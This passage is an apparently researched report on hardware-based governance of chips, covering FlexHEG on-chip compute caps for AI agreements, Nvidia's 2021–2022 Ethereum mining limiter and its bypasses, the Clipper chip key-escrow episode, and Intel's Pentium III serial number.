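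The BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) presented experiments with a tamper response that physically destroys the chip. Some arrangements shattered an Nvidia P100, while others left it intact. The experiments did not include the sensors that would detect an intruder, and a finished product would have to pass safety and transport tests before ordinary data centers could use it.

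IFP, a think tank, has proposed a three-year program costing about $30 million to produce a mature prototype, which industry would then develop into a product. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a system that needs no guarantee processor. It would tap the cables leaving a data center and record fingerprints of all the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The system would provide evidence of a violation but would not halt any work.

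Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but their estimates now make that unlikely. They thought a version added to existing hardware might take two to four years. If the manufacturer built the guarantee processor into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034.

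The first versions would also fall well short of the full design. Petrie and colleagues expect them to have weaker security and simpler rules, and say that physical protection might consist mostly of locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. Dalrymple originally envisioned a device so reliable that nobody would need to inspect the chips or even know where they were. Petrie and colleagues judge this infeasible for early versions, because a chip cannot observe its user's intentions and because they find it implausible that anyone could justify so much trust in a technology before it was widely used. Early versions would therefore need inspections, which require a register of who owns each chip and where it is. The ambitious scheme would thus depend on some of the same information as the minimal features.

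### Stopping a violation

The main reason to start with enforcement is that reporting a violation does not prevent it. By the time a verifier learns that a developer has passed the cap, the model may already exist. Petrie and colleagues add that the threat of punishment may not deter terrorists, who may not fear it, or powerful states, which may be able to resist it. If the chip itself halts the computation, enforcement depends on the hardware rather than on deterrence.

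A weak enclosure is a bigger problem for enforcement than for reporting. If chips only report, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because a state that wants to appear compliant cannot let inspectors find broken seals. But a state that has openly abandoned the agreement no longer cares about seals, so holding it to the cap requires an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can reach the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

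How much protection remains depends on how much work it takes to disable the controls on each chip. If one chip took a specialist a full day, a team of 100 would need 1,000 days to disable the controls on 100,000 chips, and their rivals might notice in the meantime. But someone who wanted to steal a model might need to break into only one device.

A flaw in the die could be much worse, since every chip of that design would have it. If an error in the guarantee processor's circuits let some traffic through uncounted, a state that discovered it might exceed the cap on all its chips without opening any enclosures, and the chips would still certify compliance. Aarne and Petrie would test one in every 1,000 finished devices, which gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered ones. Such testing would not reveal a mistake in the approved design, because the flawed devices would match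 it.

A forged update could pass the approval process and remove the cap everywhere, but a thief would need every approver's key. Disagreement among the approvers seems more likely, and it would stop the chips of operators who had done nothing wrong.

Honest operators could also lose chips to a faulty enclosure. If enclosures destroyed their chips on detecting tampering, and each chip had one false alarm every ten years on average, an operator would lose about a tenth of its chips each year. If the enclosures only recorded tampering, false alarms would lead to inspections instead, which would be a nuisance but would leave the chips working.

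### Changing the rules without new chips

Updatable rules have an advantage over limits fixed in silicon. A cap of 10^26 operations will become too loose as developers learn to do more with less computing. A signed update could lower the cap as soon as the governments agreed, without waiting for new chips. It could also correct errors in the program that counts operations.

Adjusting the programmed cap could compensate for some flaws in the die. If a faulty circuit missed one operation in five on every chip, the governments could set the cap at 8 × 10^25 to hold the true total to 10^26 operations. This works only if the error is constant. If operators could control when the circuit missed operations, no adjustment would be safe.

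An update cannot repair a weak enclosure. Governments could inspect the affected chips more often or restrict them more tightly, but this would penalize every honest operator who had bought the same model.

A flaw in the approval process is the hardest to fix, because the governments would need that same process to approve the repair. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign the update that would close the gap. If approval must be unanimous, that refusal would block the update. The state's rivals would remain bound by the cap, or their chips would lock if the current version expired without an extension.

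The embedded off-switch is even harder to correct because its public key is part of the circuit. If someone stole the matching private key, the blocks that relied on it would accept forged licenses for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie suggests dividing the signing power, as with his firmware license, and using different keys for different batches of chips. The authorizers would also need secure backups, because chips would stop working permanently if every copy of their signing key were lost.

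### Sharing control among rivals

Under FlexHEG, a government that distrusts American chips, as China's distrusted the H20, could be one of the approvers of new rules, with its own signing key and a veto. Its engineers could also examine the design. This addresses fears of American control better than a manufacturer's promise does, and neither a location check nor a license from a single government offers anything similar.

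But a veto over the rules does not protect a state against a hidden weakness in the chip. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an American encryption standard. They suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor, and that the chip would work only if both processors agreed. A backdoor in one processor would then not be enough to evade the cap. However, a fault in either processor would stop the chip, and each bloc might be able to sabotage the other's chips. They also mention a version with three processors that decide by majority, which would keep the chip running if one failed.

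Suspicion about the enclosure is harder to settle because engineers cannot verify a physical barrier as rigorously as software or a processor's logic. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that each has good reason to make them strong.

They also use a simple model of two rival states to ask which kind of agreement would last longer. The value of staying in the agreement is 1, and losing a race to develop AI is worth nothing, as is a catastrophe. Let W be the value of winning the race, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to cheat would win if it did not. Cheating does not pay as long as

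W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, this holds if p is below about 0.74. When chips only report, a state that catches its rival cheating can abandon the limits at once, so p may stay close to 0.5. Cheating is then worth about 0.68, and both states do better by staying. Under an enforced cap, the honest state must first work out how to remove the cap from its own chips, which gives the cheater a longer lead. If that raised p to 0.8, cheating would be worth 1.08 and the agreement would be in danger. The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If W were 2, the threshold for p would fall to about 0.56.

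Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, as long as it dealt with the risks that led to it. They make an exception for cases where a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but they did not find such cases plausible in 2025.

Petrie and colleagues, who designed the most ambitious scheme, sketch a path that starts with the attestation used in commercial confidential computing rather than with the scheme's most ambitious use. Governments would first require stronger versions of this attestation for certain exports, and these early deployments would expose major flaws. If states later wanted an agreement, they could verify it with the improved system, and enforced rules would remain optional.

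They also describe a compromise called a binding commitment, in which a chip's owner locks it to a rule for a fixed period and lets others check that the lock is in place. Two rivals could each commit to the same cap for six months and renew if both were satisfied. If one found a way around the cap, the other would still be bound until its commitment ran out, but the cheater could not extend that period by refusing to sign an update.

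## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021–2022

Guarantee processors and embedded off-switches are still designs, but Nvidia has sold chips with a much simpler workload limit to the public. From February 2021, it shipped many of its GeForce gaming graphics cards with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the card's mining speed. Nvidia later called the feature Lite Hash Rate, or LHR.

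### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

At that time, Ethereum rewarded people with new coins for solving numerical puzzles by trial and error. Miners used graphics cards to calculate a hash for each guess, so their income from a card depended on its hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). When the price of the coins rose sharply, miners bought cards faster than Nvidia could supply them.

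Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* presented the limiter as a way to get cards to gamers. The limiter would first appear on the RTX 3060, on sale from February 25, 2021, and Nvidia would sell miners a separate line of cards without display outputs. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070*, pointed out that the arrangement also benefited Nvidia commercially. The mining cards sold for higher prices, and miners would have fewer gaming cards to resell when the boom ended, which would help prevent a flood of second-hand cards like the one in 2018.

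The driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, looked for features of Ethereum's algorithm. Nvidia disclosed few details, but Smith explained that this was fairly easy because Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory, which is very different from what games and most other programs do. He had not seen the limiter slow anything else. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that it also didn't slow the mining of many other cryptocurrencies, since it responded only to Ethereum's algorithm and close relatives.

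Halving the speed made mining less profitable but did not prevent it. An unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in March 2021, enough to pay back its $329 list price in about 66 days. At half speed, this would have taken more than four months, but earnings would have returned to about $5 a day if the coin's price had doubled.

Nvidia first told reporters that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company then narrowed its claim, saying that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver because the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another through a "secure handshake".

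### The driver released by mistake

The first reports that the limiter had been broken were false. In early March 2021, gaming and cryptocurrency sites repeated a claim that Chinese miners had defeated it. For its article *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter*, The Block asked miners and mining pool operators, and none had seen a working bypass.

Nvidia then caused a real failure itself. In the second week of March, it gave software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing program a driver that lacked part of the limiter. Two technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that an RTX 3060 could mine at full speed with this driver (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Nvidia said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. Smith reported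 this on March 16, 19 days after the card went on sale.

The handshake did not help, because Nvidia had signed the driver. A signature check can establish who issued software, but not whether the issuer released the wrong version. The driver also had no expiry date, and people who had downloaded it could keep sharing it. Every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limiter, so miners could not have found a driver without it until this release.

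Opinions differed on how much damage the driver did. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* called the limiter "almost irrelevant" on the RTX 3060. Smith noted that the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and that some of the driver's other checks for mining still worked. Six weeks later he judged that the limiter had largely held up. His view is probably more accurate for large mining operations, the buyers Nvidia most needed to discourage.

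### Repairs for new cards only

Nvidia released a corrected driver on April 29, 2021. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require that version or a newer one, so they would reject the faulty driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had burned one or two fuses in the new chips to make them reject old firmware, and that the newer firmware in turn rejected old drivers. This would work much like the ratchet in Petrie's offline license. TechPowerUp relayed a test in which a revised card mined at about 21 MH/s from the start, whereas earlier cards had started at 40 MH/s and then slowed.

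The repair did not affect cards already sold. Nvidia could improve the limiter in later drivers, but a miner whose card accepted the March driver had no reason to install them. Nvidia sold the revised cards under the same name, so buyers could not tell them from the older cards by the label.

In late May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Because these models had originally sold without it, sellers would mark the new ones "LHR" on the box and in shop listings, Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards people had already bought would keep their full speed, as Nvidia had promised in February. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*, breaking that promise would have been unfair to people who had bought cards for mining, which was legal, and might have led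 to lawsuits.

This was a reasonable way to treat customers, but it left about eight months' production of the RTX 3080 permanently unrestricted. Nvidia also exempted its most expensive model, the RTX 3090, which was less popular with miners.

### How miners recovered their speed

Other companies then bypassed the limiter in stages. On August 15, 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a popular mining program had raised the speed of limited cards from 50% to between 68% and 70% of normal. On May 7, 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced that it had restored full mining speed on most models, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

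Nvidia had meanwhile put a third version of the limiter into two new models. This version resisted NiceHash's first release, but TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported a second release on May 19 that recovered most of the mining speed. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) listed which cards had which version.

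| Version | Cards | On sale from | Share of full speed available by late May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Original RTX 3060 | February 2021 | 100% |
| Second | Revised RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080; all RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti | May 2021 | 100% |
| Third | RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 | Early 2022 | About 90% |

The second version lasted about a year before miners fully defeated it, but the third lost most of its effect within five months. NiceHash had presumably learned from the earlier versions, as Nvidia had.

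*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, from Tom's Hardware, confirmed the full recovery on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose mining speed rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110 MH/s. The starting speed was already about 70% of the final one, so the limiter had probably become much less effective before NiceHash fully bypassed it. Tom's Hardware doubted that another update was worth Nvidia's effort, since owners could keep the drivers they had.

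The limiter also attracted criminals. One tool that supposedly removed the limit was malware. Sims reports in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that a group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia in early 2022 and threatened to publish the limiter's algorithm unless the company removed the limit from its cards. The group had first asked for money, and SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reported during the standoff that Nvidia had not agreed to any of its demands. Tom's Hardware did not connect NiceHash's later success with the stolen data. Still, the theft supports O'Gara and colleagues' warning that whoever controls a restriction becomes a target, even when the restriction only protects the supply of graphics cards.

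### The end of Ethereum mining

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that did not need mining, a change known as the Merge. This made the limiter pointless, but the limiter had already failed on most models more than four months earlier.

The limiter did little to end the card shortage either. The Block reported in May 2022 that card prices had been falling since at least the start of the year. By then, the fall in cryptocurrency prices had made mining unattractive with or without a limiter. Even at full speed, an RTX 3080 Ti earned only about $3.50 a day and would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself.

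It is harder to know whether the limiter helped gamers in 2021. About a year after the launch, HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s GPU Hash Rate Limiter Deemed Pointless By Cryptocurrency Miners* and Notebookcheck relayed the views of a few miners. One called the limiter pointless, and another had bought limited cards because scalpers had taken everything else. NiceHash, which had a business interest in saying so, said the limiter "did not discourage miners at all". These few opinions cannot show how many cards miners would have bought without the limiter. But the second miner's explanation is plausible, because in a severe shortage a card that mines at half speed may still be worth buying.

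Nvidia removed the limiter in a driver released in October 2022. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that the release notes did not mention the change and interpreted it as an attempt to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) doubted this, since few miners were left to buy the cards. In its test, an RTX 3080 Ti mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with an algorithm nearly identical to Ethereum's, sped up from 75 to 103 MH/s.

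A driver could therefore remove the limit from cards people already owned, although no driver had been able to restore it on the cards that lost it in March 2021.

### Nvidia's reputation and later limits

The episode mostly damaged Nvidia's credibility on security. No user had removed the limiter from the driver in March 2021, so the company's narrower claim was arguably still true, but the press did not make that distinction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* contrasted the mistake with Nvidia's assurances that several layers of security made the limiter unhackable. In October 2022, PC Gamer still recalled that Nvidia had launched the limiter as "supposedly untouchable". Nvidia could more easily have kept a promise only to make mining less profitable for a while.

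Nvidia showed little sign of commercial harm. Cards of every kind were selling quickly in May 2021, and Nvidia extended the limiter to more models only two months after its own mistake. But customers who wanted a graphics card had few alternatives, so their purchases are weak evidence of whether they trusted the limiter.

The mining limit did not become standard on later cards. PC Gamer had seen no mention of it for the RTX 4090, the next flagship, though by then little mining remained. Later, Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relayed an unconfirmed forum post about a card for the Chinese market that would lock itself within seconds of detecting certain workloads. Nvidia used weaker hardware in the revised version of that card to meet American export rules. Jon Peddie Research's *second best not good enough says china* describes a cut in memory from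 32 to 24 gigabytes and a narrower connection to it. No driver can undo these changes, but they slow AI and other work that needs a lot of memory. The Chinese government still banned the card.

Nvidia's 2025 post against on-chip controls, *no backdoors no kill switches no spyware*, compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The mining limiter was milder because it slowed one activity and Nvidia announced it before the sale, but it was also meant to be beyond the owner's control. The post doesn't suggest that the limiter's failure shaped Nvidia's position.

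### From mining to AI training

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognize because the algorithm was public and fixed, and the network would have rejected answers from a miner who changed the calculation. An AI developer can change the number format, the structure of the model or the way chips divide the work and still end up with a useful model.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest recognizing large training runs by the number of chips, their steady use at near-peak speed, and how they communicate with each other. They warn that an operator could disguise these signs by adding irrelevant computation or spreading the work over several data centers, and they list resistance to such manipulation as an open research question. Some of the signs also can't be detected from a single chip, which has little information about the rest of the cluster.

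False alarms would also be a greater danger, because training resembles running a finished model, or some scientific computing, much more than mining resembles running a video game.

Some workload limits work without identifying the program being run. A cap on training operations counts arithmetic whatever its purpose. Ansari describes another proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to restrict a chip's communication outside an authorized group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. This limit would apply to any program, as does the smaller memory on Nvidia's card for China. Chips with such limits do not exist yet, and O'Gara and colleagues expect them to become less effective as developers learn to train models over slower connections.

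Data centers would be easier to police than millions of consumer cards in some respects. Miners faced no penalty for using NiceHash's software, but a cloud company that bypassed a legal limit could lose its license to buy chips, and inspectors could visit its buildings. The security module that CNAS proposes could force updates, so a mistake like Nvidia's need not last for the life of the hardware. But the module would have to be in the chips from the start, and the corrected version would still have to withstand attack.

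A government trying to evade a treaty would have far more money and much more to gain than a mining software company. When Nvidia's limiter failed, gamers waited longer or paid more for their cards, and Nvidia was able to take two months to fix new ones. Anyone with an RTX 3060 could measure the failure at home, and NiceHash publicized its bypass to attract customers, whereas a state would keep a similar bypass secret.

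## The Clipper chip, 1993–1996

The US government's Clipper chip was unpopular before anyone found a flaw in it, whereas Nvidia's customers kept buying graphics cards even after the mining limiter failed. Clipper encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with legal authorization decrypt them. It did not limit computing, but it shared a problem with on-chip governance, which is that buyers would own a chip that served the government's interests as well as their own.

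The plan began with the TSD-3600, a device AT&T announced in 1992 that encrypted calls between ordinary telephones using DES, the standard commercial cipher of the time. Matt Blaze, who later found the flaw, was then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative chip. The government promised to buy many of the devices if AT&T used it, and AT&T agreed and recalled the original models.

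### How investigators would decrypt a call

The scheme relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key that unlocks someone's communications. Clipper used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, so it had about 17 million (2^24) times as many possible keys. The government let a panel of outside experts examine the cipher. They estimated that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what it then cost to try every DES key. The cost would have to halve 24 times, which takes 36 years if the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

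Each chip also had its own permanent key. NIST held one half and the Treasury Department held the other.

1. Two Clipper phones agree on a temporary key for the call.
2. Each chip sends a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contains the chip's serial number and a copy of the temporary key, which the chip has encrypted with its permanent key.
3. Investigators record the call and the access field. They unlock the field with a key common to all Clipper chips and read the serial number.
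4. They show the two agencies their legal authorization, and each agency releases its half of that chip's permanent key.
5. Investigators combine the halves, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

Neither agency could listen in alone, because each held only half of each key. But the two collections of key halves together could unlock every Clipper phone. An FBI briefing to the White House (Sessions 1993, in *Clipper Encryption*) warned that a leak of the full list could allow unauthorized access, and that losing the list would shut out legitimate investigators.

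### A voluntary standard with official backing

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), which announced the chip on April 16, described the program as voluntary. Americans could keep using other encryption, and manufacturers did not have to build Clipper into their products. Officials hoped federal purchases would make the chip popular anyway. The government was the country's largest buyer of information technology, and companies that wanted to exchange encrypted calls with its agencies would need compatible equipment.

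The FBI briefing proposed buying 9,000 of the first 10,000 AT&T devices for about $1,000 each. The $9 million would come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. The public announcement mentioned only "several thousand" devices. In February 1994 the government adopted the technology as a federal standard, and the White House (1994) said it would also allow exports of products with key escrow.

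Export rules could also give a company a strong commercial reason to accept Clipper, even though it was free to reject the chip in the United States. The government treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a license to sell them abroad, and it rarely approved strong encryption. Many companies did not want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker one at home as well.

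The government also declined to promise that the program would stay voluntary. When asked whether it might restrict other encryption by law, the White House called this a "fundamental policy question" for a later review. Some critics saw Clipper as a first step toward a ban, and at least one agency did want one. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin's history based on interviews with participants, a classified FBI report argued in 1992 for prohibiting encryption that police could not decrypt in real time.

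### Opposition before the flaw

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that NIST asked for public comments in July 1993 and received 320, two of them positive. Twenty-six large computer companies had already criticized the plan through their trade association. An online petition against it gathered more than 50,000 signatures, and 80% of Americans opposed the chip in a March 1994 CNN/Time poll.

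Privacy groups did not want the government to hold the keys, even in halves, because officials might misuse them or thieves might steal them. Cryptographers objected that the cipher, Skipjack, was secret. The expert panel had found no weakness in it, but nobody else could check the panel's work, so companies could not independently confirm that Skipjack was safer than the products they already used.

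Exporters expected foreign customers to avoid equipment if US agencies held its encryption keys. A foreign company might object even to a lawful American wiretap, so the concern would remain even if the agencies followed their own rules.

Cost also mattered. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives a price of $26 for a programmed chip, a small part of the price of a $1,000 telephone device. But a software company would have had to compare that $26 with encryption in software, which was increasingly possible at almost no extra cost per copy. Only one company supplied the chips, so buyers could not look for a better price elsewhere.

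Many people also asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had announced it could decrypt. Defenders of the program could reply that criminals are often careless and some would use whatever equipment was common.

### Blaze's finding and the government's response

In 1994 Blaze found that a user could use the chip's encryption while preventing investigators from recovering the key. The New York Times reported this on its front page on June 2 (Markoff 1994, *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*).

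The flaw could have left police unable to understand a call they had intercepted with a court order, but it did not expose anyone's calls. This was a missed violation, whereas Clipper's critics mostly feared abuse by the controller. Those who disliked Clipper because the government could listen had, if anything, slightly less to fear from the flawed version.

The NSA did not dispute the finding. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* said the designers had knowingly accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. It quoted Blaze's own draft to show that his method was impractical for live telephone calls, and argued that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would choose something easier, such as a device without escrow. This was a fair account of the technical risk, but it also supported the critics who had said that criminals would use other products.

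AT&T argued that the finding was irrelevant to its phones, because Blaze had tested a prototype card for encrypting computer data. CyberWire Dispatch (1994), an online newsletter, quoted an AT&T spokesman making this argument and an unnamed NSA source who called the paper "a major embarrassment for the program" and promised a fix. Blaze has since explained that he used the card because it was easier to test, and that its chip included all of Clipper's functions. AT&T was probably right that the phones were at less practical risk, but the weakness was in the design that the phones and the card shared.

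The NSA had given Blaze the card and agreed that he could publish his results. The expert panel had studied the cipher, which was sound, but the flaw was in the mechanism that gave investigators access. AT&T's spokesman acknowledged that Clipper had not undergone the kind of testing Blaze did on the card.

### Why the chips were hard to correct

Blaze told the Times that a few simple changes would remove the flaw, but that the government might have to start the design over. The access feature was part of a sealed, tamper-resistant chip that kept owners from reading the secret cipher or changing how the chip worked. In AT&T's device, the chip was also soldered to the circuit board. The government could not send out a corrected version as Nvidia did with its drivers. Agencies were already ordering Clipper phones when the flaw became public.

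Replacing 9,000 phones at the original price would have cost another $9 million, which the government could afford. A redesign would have been harder because engineers would have had to decide whether corrected phones should accept calls from the older ones. If they did, the flaw might have remained usable on those calls, but otherwise the first customers would have owned expensive phones that could not make encrypted calls to the new ones.

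The government was the only major customer for AT&T's Clipper device, and most of the units it bought stayed unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's photo page *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Distrust alone probably does not explain why they went unused, because federal employees had less reason than private buyers to fear that the government held their keys.

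### Did the flaw kill the program?

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to the chip. They add that the discovery made the government look unqualified to dictate technical standards, since the flaw could shut it out of its own surveillance system. The timing partly supports their account. Seven weeks after the Times published the finding, Markoff reported an "abrupt and significant reversal" by the administration in *Administration Reverses Itself on Wiretapping Technology* (1994). In January 1995 an analyst in the Wall Street Journal called the chip dead, and by 1996 it was defunct.

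Jarvis and Martin give the flaw much less weight. They interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, including officials from the NSA, the Commerce Department and the White House. None named Blaze's finding as the decisive cause. Most pointed to the technology companies' argument that foreign customers would buy encryption from other countries. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's working group on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Richard George of the NSA disagreed and credited court rulings and public anger about privacy.

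These interviews took place in 2021, more than 25 years after the finding, and only about a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to participate. Former officials may also prefer to remember giving in because of an economic argument rather than an embarrassing mistake. But Jarvis and Martin point out that the government was still promoting key escrow in 1997, three years after the flaw became public.

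The two histories are partly about different events, since Kehl and colleagues describe the end of one chip, while Jarvis and Martin explain the end of the whole policy. The flaw could have hastened the chip's end without much affecting the policy. Blaze thinks his paper may have sped up Clipper's demise, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sturdier mechanism, because the hardware was expensive and storing so many keys was dangerous.

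The technical flaw commonly blamed for Clipper's failure is therefore only part of the explanation. The comments, the petition and the poll all came before the flaw became known. Fixing it would not have addressed any of the objections about privacy, secrecy, exports or cost, and would have made the chip more effective at the function many of its critics opposed.

### Key escrow after Clipper

The government's later proposals dropped the special chip, which removed the flaw Blaze had found. They also responded to several older objections.

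| Objection to Clipper | Change in later proposals | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies held the keys | Certified private companies would hold them | Investigators could still get the keys, and thieves would still want them |
| The cipher was secret | Companies could choose a cipher, at first with keys of up to 64 bits | The government still limited its strength |
| It needed a special chip | Software could do the work | Somebody had to pay for storing and protecting the keys |
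| Exports were restricted | Companies that adopted the system could export stronger encryption | Foreign customers might still distrust it |

Opponents nevertheless called the new versions "Clipper II" and "Clipper III". In July 1996 the administration announced a version called "key recovery" and presented it partly as a service for customers who had lost their own keys. In October it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future products. The licenses would last six months at a time so that the government could check the companies' progress.

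Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop the idea, and more than 50 eventually joined. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, belonged to the alliance but still attacked the policy in the New York Times in September 1997. He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members had wanted to help, while others had just not wanted to refuse a government proposal outright. Joining was therefore weak evidence of renewed trust, just as adopting Nvidia's tracking software is weak evidence of trust among cloud companies now.

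In May 1997 a group of technical experts that included Blaze concluded that key recovery on the scale the government wanted would make systems less secure and much more expensive. The OECD declined to endorse key escrow that year, and the European Commission rejected it. By the end of 1997 the administration had largely given up, and in September 1999 it announced that it would remove almost all export restrictions on retail encryption products.

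The dispute returned after Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default in 2014 and the FBI asked for access. Several of the 1997 experts contributed to a new paper, *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), which used the 1990s as a precedent. It cited their finding that nobody knew how to build key escrow securely on a large scale, and said that internet companies had resisted it because it was expensive, risky and difficult to govern. The paper also cited a narrower requirement that did become law, under which telephone networks must give police access. In a small number of cases, attackers, some working for governments, had exploited weaknesses related to that access. Steven Bellovin, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote in *Keys under the Doormat* (2015) that the technical problems were separate from the privacy concerns.

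This argument is stronger than one based only on the flaw Blaze found, because a better engineer might avoid that flaw but would still have to protect the stored keys. It has not persuaded Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when Clipper appeared. *A history of backdoors* (2015) quotes him blaming the media for a "distorted history" of the chip. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that escrow might have sold abroad if each country had kept the keys for its own market, and that nobody had examined the industry's claims closely.

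### Would a narrower version have fared better?

The government never tried a minimal first step, so we can only guess how opponents would have responded, but there is some evidence of what they might have accepted. In December 1993 a coalition of technology companies and privacy groups, the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group (1993), offered "tentative acceptance" of Clipper if it was a truly voluntary alternative to other encryption. The coalition treated the freedom to export competing products as an important test of whether Clipper was voluntary. The government could have met that condition without changing the chip, by relaxing the export rules and promising not to restrict other encryption.

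Such a promise would probably have reduced the opposition considerably. But it would have left Clipper competing with cheaper products to which the government had no keys, so people would likely have tolerated the chip but seldom bought it, and investigators would have gained little.

The government could instead have started with phones for its own employees, with each agency keeping the keys to its own devices. Agencies already had a use for encrypted phones, and the devices cost about half as much as the secure phones the FBI was buying. Blaze's finding would probably have been a problem for the agencies' security staff rather than front-page news about a national wiretapping plan, and the government could have corrected the design before asking anyone else to rely on it.

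But a successful trial inside the government would have shown only that the mechanism worked. Officials would have faced the same objections about government keys and foreign sales once they proposed the chip for the public. Critics might also have seen the trial as preparation for a mandate, much as Chinese regulators treated American tracking proposals as a reason to distrust the H20. A narrower start would probably have made the flaw less damaging, but it is unlikely to have made the public accept key escrow.

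## The Trusted Platform Module and Microsoft's Palladium

The US government never tried a narrow version of Clipper, but a few years later the computer industry tried both a narrow start and an ambitious one on personal computers. Intel gave its processors serial numbers. A consortium designed a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what software a computer starts. Microsoft then planned a much larger scheme, Palladium, that would have used such a chip to keep some programs and data beyond the computer owner's control.

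### Intel's processor serial number

In January 1999 Intel announced that each of its forthcoming Pentium III processors would contain a unique 96-bit number, set at the factory, that any program could read. Intel said the number would make online purchases safer and help companies keep track of their computers. This was about as narrow as an identity feature can be, since it neither monitored nor restricted what a computer did.

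Privacy groups expected websites to use the serial number to follow people around the internet. ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) explained that sites already recognized returning visitors with cookies, but one site's cookies were useless to another, whereas every site could read the same serial number. Intel had planned to let users switch the number off, but it would have come back on at every restart. Three groups announced a boycott on January 25. Within hours, Intel changed the default to off, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999).

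The campaign continued despite this. In February Intel said the setting was not an issue for corporate computers, and the lobby group Junkbusters accused it of deceiving the public, according to CNN Money's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999). Tech Monitor reported that two other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments of the chip. Computerworld New Zealand reported that a German magazine had found the off switch less secure than Intel had claimed.

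Sun Microsystems was already putting serial numbers in its processors when Intel added them to the Pentium III, according to the Newtown Bee, which also reported an Arizona legislator's plan to ban the Intel chip from the state. But Intel made about 85% of the world's computer processors, and most people who would own a Pentium III had not asked for a serial number.

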